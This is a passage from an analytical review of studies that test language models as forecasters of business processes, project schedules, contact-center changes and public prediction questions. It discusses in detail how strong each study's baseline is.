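| Emergency department | 259 | 132 | 115 | 2,077 | 97 |

With 100 training cases, Gemini had the lowest average error in each of the three processes, although its lead at the hospital was small compared with the variation between runs. With the full logs (6,792 to 30,394 training cases), PGTNet's error was 16% to 45% lower than Gemini's. A language model therefore looks most useful for a new process, before the organization has enough history to train another model.

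Replacing the names of steps and fields with four-character codes raised Gemini's error by 42% for loans and 71% for account closures, and made it 18 times as large at the hospital. An organization that scrambles its records for privacy before giving them to a language model may make the model much less useful.

Gemini's forecasts were more accurate than simple rules taken from its explanations, such as averaging the times of similar cases. The study did not compare the forecasts with a constant baseline, such as the median of the 100 cases.

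### Tests on private company records

Public logs and open-source trackers may not represent a company's internal records. Vila Pons, Tzachristas and Antoniou (2026), in *LLMs on Tabular Data with Limited Semantics*, worked with BMW Group and used data from two internal systems of a large carmaker. One registers newly built prototype vehicles, and the other records visits to the department that modifies them for testing. The task was to predict which of 284,271 vehicles would ever need such a visit, and 4.4% did.

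CatBoost, trained on the fields, had an AUC of 0.997, while Claude Sonnet 4, given a vehicle's record and a few examples, had 0.500. The data contained only codes in place of category values, so the model could not use their meaning. The interval around the model's AUC ran from 0.500 to 0.500, which suggests that it gave the same answer for every vehicle. The test was also small, with 200 vehicles and about nine visits.

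Language models did better as part of a larger system. A conventional classifier that also used a language model's outputs scored a weighted F1 of 0.626 at predicting which of 15 types of work a vehicle would need, compared with 0.621 for the best hand-built conventional model. A tool that automatically builds and combines conventional models scored 0.654 without a language model.

An AUC of 0.997 for predicting a future event is somewhat suspicious. Vila Pons and colleagues removed fields that would reveal the outcome, but they didn't split the vehicles by date. A registration table copied years later may also contain other traces of what happened, as the trial register did.

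The study didn't use a language model to predict how long each visit would take. Its best conventional method was off by 4.9 days on average, while the median visit lasted four days. It includes no baseline that predicts the same length for every visit. It does include simple baselines for the monthly average length of visits, and machine learning on recent values appeared to do better, with an average error of 3.16 days against 4.16 for a three-month moving average.

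The other reported figures make that win doubtful. R² compares a method's squared error with the variance of the actual values, so the R² and error figures together imply that the actual values varied about five times as much for the moving average as for the machine learning methods. The moving average therefore can't have forecast the same values as the other methods, and its errors aren't comparable with theirs.

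Sales teams usually lack the detailed milestone tables that construction projects keep, so *Forecasting Sales Delay through Time-aware Analysis of Sales Events in Textual Reports* (2026) predicts delays from the dated events in written sales reports. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, they tried to calculate the delay from the dates in the text. A program can do that arithmetic more reliably once the dates are in a table.

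When a text was written can matter more than how detailed it is. On about 14,000 workers' compensation disputes in North Carolina, ready-made language models picked the winner as well as or better than trained text classifiers when they read the findings of fact, but did worse when they read only the issues listed for the hearing. The findings are established at the hearing and appear in the same document as the award, whereas an insurer deciding whether to contest a claim has something much closer to the list of issues. The comparison used trained classifiers as its baselines, not the share of disputes that workers usually win.

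### Which baselines do project offices already have?

None of these tests compares a language model with the two established methods for forecasting projects, reference class forecasting and earned value.

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's outcome from the record of similar projects and ignores the details of the plan. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed it for large public works. It has three steps:

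1. Choose a set of finished projects of the same kind.
2. Divide each one's actual duration by the duration in its original plan.
3. Apply the resulting range of ratios to the new project's plan.

Suppose ten past system upgrades had ratios of actual to planned duration of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.5. The median is 1.2, so a new upgrade with a 12-month plan should take about 14 months. Three of the ten finished on time, so 30% is a reasonable estimate of the new upgrade's chance of doing so. Eight finished within 1.5 times the plan, so an office that wants an 80% chance of meeting its deadline should promise 18 months.

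The range needs updating as the project runs. If the upgrade is still unfinished after 15 months, it has run for 1.25 times its planned duration, and only the four slowest past projects remain comparable. Their median ratio is 1.7, which gives a total of about 20 months.

In an example published by Padella and colleagues, Gemini did not make this update. A loan application for 18,000 euros had been running for 8,571 minutes, about six days. Gemini found 20 past applications for similar amounts, dropped one extreme value and forecast the median of the rest, 9,713 minutes, which left 19 hours to go. But nine of those 19 applications had finished in less than 8,571 minutes, which this one could no longer do. The median of the other ten is about 17,200 minutes, which would leave about six more days.

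The choice of class is the method's weak point. A narrow class may have only three members, and a broad one may mix office moves with software projects. It makes sense to have a language model read old project descriptions to find comparable cases, and a spreadsheet can then calculate the median.

Earned value forecasts a project from its own progress so far. It requires a budget spread over time and a regular estimate of how much of the work is done. Temirbekova (2025), in *An Application of Deep Learning Models for Project Cost and Duration Forecasting*, sets out the main quantities. Planned value is the budget for the work that should be done by now, earned value is the budget for the work actually done, and actual cost is the money spent. The cost forecast is:

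cost performance index = earned value ÷ actual cost

forecast final cost = total budget ÷ cost performance index

Suppose a 12-month project has a budget of $1.2 million, spread evenly over the months. After six months, the team has done work budgeted at $450,000 and spent $540,000. Its cost index is 0.83, and the forecast final cost is $1.44 million.

For the finishing date, the usual method is earned schedule, the point in the plan at which the team should have done the work it has now done:

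earned schedule = c + (EV − PV_c) ÷ (PV_{c+1} − PV_c)

Here EV is the earned value, PV_c is the planned value at the end of month c, and c is the last month whose planned value the team has reached. In the example, the team has earned $450,000, which is halfway between the planned values for month 4 ($400,000) and month 5 ($500,000), so the earned schedule is 4.5 months. The team has covered 4.5 months of the plan in six months, or 75% of the planned pace, and dividing the planned 12 months by 0.75 gives a forecast duration of 16 months.

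An older schedule index, earned value divided by planned value, is unreliable near the end of a project. When a late project finishes, both values equal its full budget, so the index returns to 1 however late the project is. Earned schedule avoids this problem because it measures progress in units of time. Both methods assume that the team will keep working at the same pace, and their accuracy depends on the estimate of how much work is done.

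Temirbekova compared earned value with a boosted tree and a small neural network, using 181 projects from one library and eight from another. The neural network was at least as accurate as the other methods in the early and middle stages of a project, and slightly less accurate in the late stage.

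## Can a model predict what a change to the operation will do?

An organization can check a forecast of next week's calls by waiting a week, but waiting isn't enough to check a forecast of what a change will do. Siddiqui and Perera give the example of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced in July 2025 that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer-service roles. The staff union then reported rising call volumes, and in August the bank reversed the decision. Nobody could observe how many calls would have come in without the bot.

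An organization's records can also be misleading. Managers tend to add evening staff when they expect a rush, so the evenings with the most staff may also have the longest waits. A model that relied on these records alone could predict that extra staff make callers wait longer.

Testers therefore need an estimate of the outcome they can't observe. They can get one from a simulator or from a randomized trial, which leaves a similar group unchanged. Comparing the months before and after a change is easier, but the difference also includes the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

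### A simulated contact center

For the main part of RehearsalBench, Siddiqui and Perera used a simulator. The test ran as follows:

1. They used one bank's call records from January to June 1999 to estimate how often each type of call arrived, how long staff spent on it, how long callers were willing to wait and how many called again.
2. They gave the simulator the real arrival times and staffing for the rest of that year, and for a second bank's loan line from 2001 to 2003. Its overall results matched the records.
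3. They varied the estimates to create 14 fictional banks with 4,700 to 17,300 calls a week. Each bank had 26 weeks of management reports, a staff roster and a cost sheet.
4. Ten language models worked on each bank twice. Each model first chose its own plan. In a fresh conversation, it then forecast the effects of six to eight changes, the same ones for every model, such as cutting two staff, deploying an AI voice agent or giving staff two hours of coaching a month.
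5. For each change, the model estimated the effect on five outcomes: the share of callers who hang up, the average wait, the time staff spend per call, repeat contacts and staff cost. It also gave an 80% prediction interval for each effect.
6. The simulator ran 200 random 13-week call sequences with and without each change. The interval score then compared the forecasts with the simulated effects.

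Nine models completed enough runs to be ranked. All nine beat a forecast of no effect, by margins ranging from 53% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 77% for GPT-6 Astra. On average, every model also got the direction of each effect right, even when it wasn't obvious. For example, coaching increased the share of callers who hung up, because it took staff off the phones.

All the models overstated the size of the same three effects:

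| Change | Effect | Simulated size | Models' average forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for staff | Shorter calls | 8.6 seconds | 9.0–12.6 seconds |
| Callbacks for waiting callers | Shorter waits | 0.2 seconds | 1.1–5.4 seconds |
| AI voice agent | More repeat contacts | 0.10 percentage points | 0.46–0.58 percentage points |

The callback forecasts were up to 27 times too large, but a manager would hardly notice an error of five seconds. The forecast errors for the voice agent matter more. In a center with 10,000 calls a week, the models forecast around 50 extra repeat contacts, while the simulator produced about 10.

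Siddiqui and Perera suggest that vendor documents in the test materials misled the models by exaggerating the products' benefits. They haven't tested this, and they note that it doesn't explain the voice agent result well, because extra repeat contacts are a drawback. The models may also have been closer to the truth than the simulator, because the simulated increase in repeat contacts depends on a range that Siddiqui and Perera chose.

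The models also differed in how well calibrated their uncertainty intervals were. The best forecasters' intervals contained the simulated effect 80% to 100% of the time, so if anything they were too wide. The intervals of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often contained only 11% to 50% of the effects.

Seven of the nine ranked models chose plans that saved an average of 5% to 7% compared with making no change. But on the two banks where no available plan reliably beat making no change, no model explicitly recommended leaving things alone. An organization that asks a language model which change to make should therefore decide separately whether to make one.

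### How strong is the no-effect baseline?

The 53% to 77% gains depend on a very weak baseline, which forecasts an effect of exactly zero with an interval of zero width. No sensible planner would be that certain that nothing will happen, and the interval score penalizes the baseline heavily because every unit of error adds ten points of penalty.

Suppose a change shortens the average wait by 8 seconds. The baseline scores 80 (lower is better). A planner who knows nothing about the change but gives a range from 10 seconds shorter to 10 seconds longer scores 20. If the change has no effect, the baseline scores 0 and the planner still scores 20. Over a mixture of such cases, the planner scores much better than the baseline.

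We can estimate how much of the models' gain a better range alone would provide. If effects follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s, the average effect is 0.80s in size, so the zero-width baseline scores 7.98s. The best single range runs from −1.28s to 1.28s and scores 3.51s. This gives

gain from the range alone = 1 − 3.51/7.98 = 56%

A forecast of no change, with the usual amount of variation, would therefore do about as well as the weaker models. The next table shows the published scores recalculated against that baseline.

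| Model | Gain over zero effect, zero width | Estimated gain over zero effect, fitted range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 59% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 55% | −2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53% | −7% |

These estimates are rough. A single range helps less if a few changes have much larger effects than the rest. With a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than the normal, the gain from the range alone is 48%. To use the fitted range, the planner also has to know how large such effects usually are, which takes a record of past changes. Still, the strongest models very probably forecast something real about these changes, while little evidence remains that the weakest ones do.

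### Forecasts of 33 real changes

Siddiqui and Perera used a better baseline when they tested 12 models on 33 real organizational changes. Sixteen were open-source software teams adopting AI coding tools, nine were at government contact centers, six came from randomized workplace trials, and two came from the contact center of a US bank. The models received only information from before each change, with names, dates and quantities disguised.

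The baseline again forecasts no effect, but its range reflects how much the outcome normally fluctuates. Siddiqui and Perera calculated the same before-and-after difference at dates when no change took place, and used the 10th to 90th percentiles of the results as the range. For the randomized trials, they compared random halves of the group that the change didn't affect. They call this a calibrated no-change forecast. It is the better baseline for an organization to use because it needs only the organization's own past data and its range accounts for uncertainty.

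At least eight of the 12 models beat the baseline. Scores are in standard deviations of the usual fluctuation, and a negative score means less error than the baseline. The models ranked fourth to eighth scored between −1.18 and −0.98. If the fluctuations are normally distributed, the baseline's own error is at least 2.56, the width of its range, so these models reduced the error by at most 38% to 46%. The reduction would be smaller if many outcomes fell outside that range.

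An even better baseline would be the average effect of similar changes elsewhere. To forecast an AI coding tool's effect on one software team, a planner could use the average effect on the other 15, as in reference class forecasting. The study doesn't include this comparison, which would show whether the models predicted anything specific to a team or mainly the typical effect of AI tools.

Only the six randomized trials directly compare a group that got the change with a similar group that did not. In the others, the "observed effect" is a difference between two periods, so a model could match it by forecasting a trend unrelated to the change.

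The real changes also hardly separate the models. A test for differences in their scores gave p = 0.07, which met the threshold of 0.2 that Siddiqui and Perera had set in advance but would not meet the usual 0.05. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the simulated banks (rank correlation 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92), though the correlation fell to 0.73 without the two US bank changes. Models whose intervals had good coverage in one test also tended to have it in the other, so the similar ranking may partly reflect skill at judging uncertainty. A buyer can't rely on these results to choose between two mid-ranked models.

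Siddiqui works for the company Afterflow, and Perera is an independent contributor. They published the results for each model but keep the simulator, the scoring code and the materials for the real changes private to protect future tests. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the gains against a stronger baseline, and the study's figures warrant some caution until an independent group repeats it.

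### What do randomized trials and A/B tests show?

Randomized trials can estimate what would have happened without a change, because a comparable group goes without it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no web access, and the results came out after the models' training cutoffs.

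On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Always forecasting zero gave an error of 0.040, and forecasting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035. GPT-6 Astra's skill score was 47% against the first baseline and 39% against the second, which is strict because it is calculated with hindsight. The model's prediction intervals also had close to their stated coverage.

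The forecasts overstated effect sizes only slightly. A line fitted through forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86 to 0.90 for the three newest models, so an effect tended to be 10% to 14% smaller than its forecast. RehearsalBench's fivefold error may be larger because of the simulator's assumptions. Another possible reason is that a study plan describes the treatment, participants and outcome in much more detail than a manager's proposal does, and Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate for longer plans.

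The sample is small, at 21 papers, and a few of them account for much of the error. The screening also kept only the questions that Vivalt could match to a published number, about a tenth of those drafted. Still, these results are the best evidence so far that language models can forecast the size of a real effect better than simple baselines.

A model may score well on such a test using only information about the setting, so a good score doesn't prove that its forecast depends on the change. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) checks this for medical trials by removing the treatment from the prompt. A large language model's skill score fell only from 0.570 to 0.462. Including the treatment therefore reduced the model's error by about 20% (interval 8% to 31%), and for two smaller models the reduction was 8%. Naming the wrong drug made the forecasts much worse than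 naming none, so the large model did use the treatment information. An organization can run the same check by comparing forecasts made with and without the proposed change in the prompt.

Language models have done much worse at picking the winners of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to random groups of visitors. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gave Gemini 3 Flash screenshots of both versions for 330 real tests. The new version had won 76% of the time in the full collection, so always choosing it would give high accuracy. Dooskin used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. Gemini's kappa was 0.14 on all the tests and 0.11 on those with statistically significant winners, where the interval included zero.

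Dooskin also had the model judge each test many times and looked at the cases where all its judgments agreed. In 33 such cases, from tests held out for a final check, the model was right 76% of the time, while always choosing the new version would have been right 94% of the time. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells a tool of this kind, so it had little reason to publish such a discouraging result unless it was accurate.

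The collection came from an agency's library of past tests, which probably favors successes. Dooskin cites a finding that only 10% to 20% of expert-designed changes win at companies with mature testing programs. At such a company, the baseline to beat is always predicting that the new version won't win, while the best simple rule for the library is to predict that it will. The base rate has to come from the organization's own tests, including the failures that nobody wrote up.

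Some researchers have language models play the participants in a test instead of forecasting the result directly. In Persson (2026), *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the human effect in headline tests from the website Upworthy. Persson closed the gap by adjusting the outputs with data from real people. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) cites studies in which models found the main effects of an experiment but may have exaggerated their size. Because the errors can run in either direction, an organization can't correct them by halving every forecast.

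### What if the new setting is outside the record?

An organization may want to estimate the effect of a change from its past changes, such as weeks with more or fewer evening staff. *WhatIf-Bench* tests how well forecasters do this, using simulators of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each history contains up to 64 events in which one to five inputs, such as a system's capacity, moved away from their normal values and the target series responded. The forecaster then receives the input values for one more event and predicts the response.

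Half of the tasks repeat the settings of a past event, and the other half use settings beyond anything in the history. If a call center has always had 8 to 12 evening staff, predicting what happens with 11 is the first kind of task, and predicting what happens with 16 is the second. The table shows skill scores relative to a baseline that repeats the last value.

| Forecaster | All tasks | Settings in the history | Settings outside the history |
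|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-3 (foundation model) | 61.6% | about 75% | about 42% |
| TS-ICL (foundation model) | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted tree) | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

The best foundation model, t0-gamma, scored 64.5%, below both language models. Claude Opus 4.8 had roughly half the error of XGBoost. Repeating the last value is again a weak baseline because it ignores the planned change and any daily cycle. XGBoost is a fairer comparison, although the researchers did not tune it and gave it only the inputs at each moment, without the target's past values.

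Every forecaster did much worse on settings outside the history. Trees fail there because they predict by averaging past cases and can't go beyond them. The fall was larger when several inputs changed at once. With one input, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 75% on new settings, but with five they scored 19% and 15%, behind t0-gamma at 27%. A reorganization that changes staffing, opening hours and call routing together resembles the harder tasks.

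Claude Opus 4.8's skill on new settings rose from 24% with the fewest past events to 58% with the most. Organizations could make such forecasts easier by trying changes in small steps, one at a time, and recording the date and size of each.

Real records will be harder to use than these simulated histories, in which every listed input affects the target, increasing an input never reverses its effect, and events don't happen in response to the target. The test therefore leaves out cases such as managers adding staff because they expect a rush. The language models took several minutes per series, while most of the foundation models took under half a second, but that difference hardly matters for a decision an organization makes once a quarter.

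### Did a simple rule beat every model at running a company?

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests whether language models can act on such predictions. An agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million, and sets prices, advertising, development spending and computing capacity. Each of 16 models had three attempts. The best attempt, by Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.63 million, and only three models finished any attempt with more than $1 million. A simple rule without a language model ended with $15.76 million.

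The rule sets fixed prices, spends a fixed amount each day on product development and advertising for a single group of customers, and adjusts capacity to recent use. It stops optional spending when cash falls to $100,000.

The comparison favors the rule in two ways. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the simulation, with the same random seed used to test the models, and reported the best one. The rule also chooses advertising channels from the simulator's table of which channel works best for each customer group, while the models had to work this out from sales data. A fair test would withhold the table, choose the rule on some simulated companies, and score it on others. The published result shows that a steady strategy could earn more than the models did, but not that a manager without inside knowledge would have found it.

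The agents also forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had much smaller errors than three weaker models. The study doesn't compare any of them with a simple calculation, such as subtracting four weeks of spending at the current rate from today's balance. An agent can make its forecast more accurate by spending predictably, so a small error doesn't show that it can predict the effects of a change.

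## How far does the models' record on public questions carry over to an organization's own?

Most tests on operational records are small, simulated or limited to one company. Language models have a much longer record on public questions, such as who will win an election or whether a share price will rise, because anyone can check the answers.

### Have AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters?

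ForecastBench is a public test that collects probabilities for future events and scores them as the outcomes arrive. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

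The test has two kinds of question, which count equally in the overall score:

- **Market questions** come from four forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative), where a crowd has already put a probability on the event.
- **Dataset questions** come from a program that fills in templates using public time series. One example asks whether the average temperature at Mont-de-Marsan in France will be higher on a later date than on the forecast date.

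AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, Cassi's system had become the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. On the overall leaderboard, the institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, which is not evidence of a difference but doesn't prove that they are equal. The institute says that many of the intervals overlap and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

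The comparison relies on a small set of superforecaster answers from July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute must adjust the scores for difficulty, and it warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July 2024 result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* after talking to people at the institute.

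The forecasting platform Metaculus has more recent human forecasts, because its professionals compete with bots every season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

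### What do the critics say?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim in *Not So Fast*, published the same month. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. It also notes that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

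Its other evidence comes from a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system did as well as the market but, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The sample is small because the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year.

Good Judgment's earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, points out that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them. ForecastBench also uses only yes-or-no questions, while most of Good Judgment's clients want a range of outcomes with reasons.

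The institute had already disclosed that its human forecasts were old. The Metaculus results largely resolve that objection, but not the one about teamwork. The objection about clients' questions matters most here because an organization's own questions differ from the public ones in similar ways.

### How do simple statistics score on the dataset questions?

Dataset questions are more like operational forecasting. "Will the temperature be higher in 30 days than today?" has the same form as "Will the ticket backlog be larger in 30 days than today?" Both come with a numerical history but no crowd estimate. Matching superforecasters on such questions is a weak test of AI systems, because people don't normally ask superforecasters to extend a temperature series. Comparing the systems with simple statistical baselines is a better test.

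Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, made that comparison. (This is Kevin Murphy, not the Allan Murphy who split the Brier score into components.) The baseline, which used no language model, submitted the market price on market questions and, on dataset questions, the base rate for that type of question. Murphy's agent, BLF, runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It searches the web for up to ten steps while keeping a written summary of the evidence and a current probability, and it combines five such runs.

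Murphy scored these forecasters on 400 questions from October and November 2025 using the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. Two systems entered only one of the two rounds, so for each system the table gives the baseline's score on the questions that system answered.

| System | Dataset questions | Baseline, same questions | Overall | Baseline, same questions |
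|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 62.7 | 58.3 | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Cassi | 59.6 | 58.3 | 70.8 | 69.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 61.4 | 56.7 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Foresight-32B | 57.6 | 59.9 | 69.3 | 70.8 |

Only BLF beat the baseline overall by a statistically significant margin. On dataset questions, BLF and Grok were significantly better than the baseline, but Cassi was not. BLF's skill on these questions, measured by Brier score, was about 20%, and Cassi's was about 6%. These are back-tests of systems from 2025 and early 2026, and Cassi has since improved its system. The base rates may also be slightly too good, because the paper describes them in one place as coming only from earlier data and in another as coming from all ForecastBench questions.

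The results differed greatly by type of series. On share prices, every method did about as well as always answering 50%. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, such as whether a swimmer would still hold a world record, BLF scored 83.0, mainly because the answers were nearly certain in advance.

On temperatures, a simple count beat Cassi by 59.1 to 51.0. The count works as follows:

1. Take all past days within ten days of the same calendar date. With 14 years of data, that is about 270 days.
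2. Find the share of those days that were warmer than the forecast date.
3. Use that share as the probability, with a small correction that keeps it from reaching 0 or 1.

Murphy found that the language model did poorly with raw temperature data, so on temperature questions BLF submits the count's forecast without running the model. Part of BLF's lead over the base rate therefore doesn't come from a language model. The count's lead over Cassi is less certain than it looks, because Murphy chose the count as the best of several simple methods on these same questions. The temperatures at the French weather stations also rise and fall together (average correlation 0.93), so the 40 questions contain far fewer than 40 independent cases.

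If these patterns carry over, counting past days will be a good way to forecast a queue with strong seasonal patterns, and an unusual event, such as a tenfold jump in complaints, will have a base rate near zero, which is very hard to beat as a forecast. Both predictions are inferences from public series.

### Do the models beat the market price?

On market questions, the baseline is the price that ForecastBench shows forecasters, taken from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting this price unchanged would score 70.93 on the Brier Index. In August 2026, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than submitting the price unchanged.

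Dominus also tested 527 entries one by one. 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The test used the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). The result is therefore slightly weaker than Dominus's summary, which says that the entries lost to the price "they were handed".

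Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Dominus reports their results without the correction (p = 0.004 and 0.017) because other people had already singled them out. But the institute singled out Cassi because it led this same leaderboard, so Cassi's figure probably needs some correction.

Some models copy the prices they see. The institute reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it saw and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. For most other entries, as Dominus says, a forecast close to the price doesn't show how the system produced it. A system with web search could have looked up a newer price or reached a similar number independently.

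Dominus notes that the institute had already disclosed all of these effects and publishes a ranking that excludes models that see prices. The institute told Dominus that it scores entries on the main leaderboard against the due-date price because those entries have tools and other support. Dominus objects to how other people cite the scores but doesn't dispute the institute's own claim.

*Prophet Arena*, another live test, includes the market price as a baseline. It adds 20 new events a day from prediction markets and gives every model the same search results, prices and trading volumes (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). Differences between models therefore come from how they use the information rather than how well they search.

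Many models had small calibration errors on 1,367 events. But they also recalled past events inaccurately, misunderstood data sources, and took in new information more slowly than the market as an event's outcome approached. The last fault would matter most to a project office, because late news often determines whether a deadline is met.

### How much can a model do with the question alone?

Li and colleagues gave models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions, without prices or search. On the later questions, always forecasting the share that resolved yes would have given a Brier score of about 0.216. The four Claude models' scores were 11% to 15% lower, which is better. Qwen 32B did no better than the constant forecast, and Qwen 7B did worse.

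Scores varied much more between categories than between Claude models. Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. But the study used one base rate for all categories, so these figures don't show in which categories the model had more skill. If 14% of the weather questions resolved yes, a constant forecast of 14% would have scored 0.120, slightly better than Opus 4.1.

Scores in the smaller categories are also unreliable. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. An organization that sorts its questions by type should compare the forecasts for each type with that type's base rate and expect noisy results from a few dozen cases.

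The Claude models also tended to make their larger errors on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.75 between their squared errors, so consulting a second model from the same company adds little independent information.

### What changes when the question is internal?

An organization's own questions differ from public ones in what the forecaster can draw on.

| | Market questions | Dataset questions | An organization's own questions |
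|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd's estimate | A price, often in the prompt | None | None, but often a manager's rating or a planned date |
| Public news | Usually plenty | Some | Little |
| Past cases | Varies | Long public series | Often a short series or a few finished projects |
| Private records | None | None | Trackers, logs, emails and updates |
| Effect of the forecast on the outcome | Usually none | None | Staff can act on it |

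The difference with the best evidence is that an organization's own questions have no price. The institute runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt. Dominus found that the price improved the median run by about 16 points. Without it, the models scored 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%.

A constant forecast would probably have done better than that. About 12% of market questions in Murphy's sample resolved yes, so always answering 12% would have scored about 67. The two figures come from different sets of questions, and the institute's baseline models lack the tools of a system like Cassi. Still, the figures suggest that much of the accuracy on market questions comes from the crowd.

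Inside an organization, the closest equivalent to a market price is the project manager's rating or the official end date. If the prompt includes it, a model can score well by repeating it. To calculate the score that copying the rating would earn, the organization can find the share of past projects with each rating that finished on time, use that share as the forecast for projects with that rating, and score those forecasts. A model adds value only if it beats that score.

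An organization's own questions get less news coverage than public ones, and no public test has measured how well a system like Cassi or BLF forecasts with only internal documents to search. In the closest test, a document-search test by Tang and colleagues, the best agent found only 28% of the relevant evidence. The Claude models' skill on bare Polymarket questions shows that general knowledge helps even without search. It probably helps more with a common kind of project, such as an office move, than with a system that exists at only one company. Format may also matter, since Xu and colleagues report that prompted models can be sensitive to small changes in how a numerical series is presented.

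**Few past cases.** A small archive weakens the base rate less than one might expect. If the true completion rate is o, a base rate estimated from n past projects has an expected Brier score of

o(1 − o) × (1 + 1/n)

If the true rate is 70%, a baseline estimated from 30 past projects scores 0.217, compared with 0.210 for the exact rate. An organization with 30 comparable projects therefore has a baseline nearly as good as one with 3,000.

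The small archive makes it much harder to test a model. Claude's gain on the Polymarket questions was about 0.03. If the data were as noisy as in the milestone example, a project office would need about 350 resolved cases to confirm a gain of that size, and few have that many.

An organization's private history gives it an advantage that no public benchmark measures. Language models made good use of past cases in tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Padella and colleagues, but numerical methods did as well with the same cases or better with a larger archive. Private history is therefore a reason to expect better forecasts, though not necessarily from a language model.

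**Conditional questions.** Managers often ask conditional questions, such as whether a release will be late if two engineers leave. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such questions about a year ago, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander talked to expect gradual improvement and think the models are still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new benchmark.

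As with the call center's staffing records, a correct answer can still mislead about causes, since engineers may leave because the project is already in trouble. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether models can forecast the effect of the change itself. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and continue playing.

An organization has to write its own forecasting questions, whereas public benchmarks supply questions with fixed rules for settling them. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or left it unclear how to settle the answer. Good Judgment has an interest in showing that this work needs people, but an organization can easily check for these faults. Before asking for a forecast, it can confirm that its tracker has a field that will settle the question and that staff fill it in.

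## Are the probabilities calibrated, and does narrative reasoning make models overconfident?

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, events it gives a 90% chance happen about nine times in ten. Nel tested whether language models are calibrated in KalshiBench, published in December 2025, and concluded that leading models are systematically overconfident and that longer reasoning makes them worse. The published figures support only milder versions of both conclusions.

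### What did KalshiBench find?

KalshiBench contains 1,531 settled yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. Nel drew 300 at random from those that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models. Nearly half were about sports or politics. Each model received only the question and the rules for settling it, with instructions to consider base rates and be calibrated.

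The main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups forecasts in the same way as Allan Murphy's split of the Brier score:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |pₖ − oₖ|

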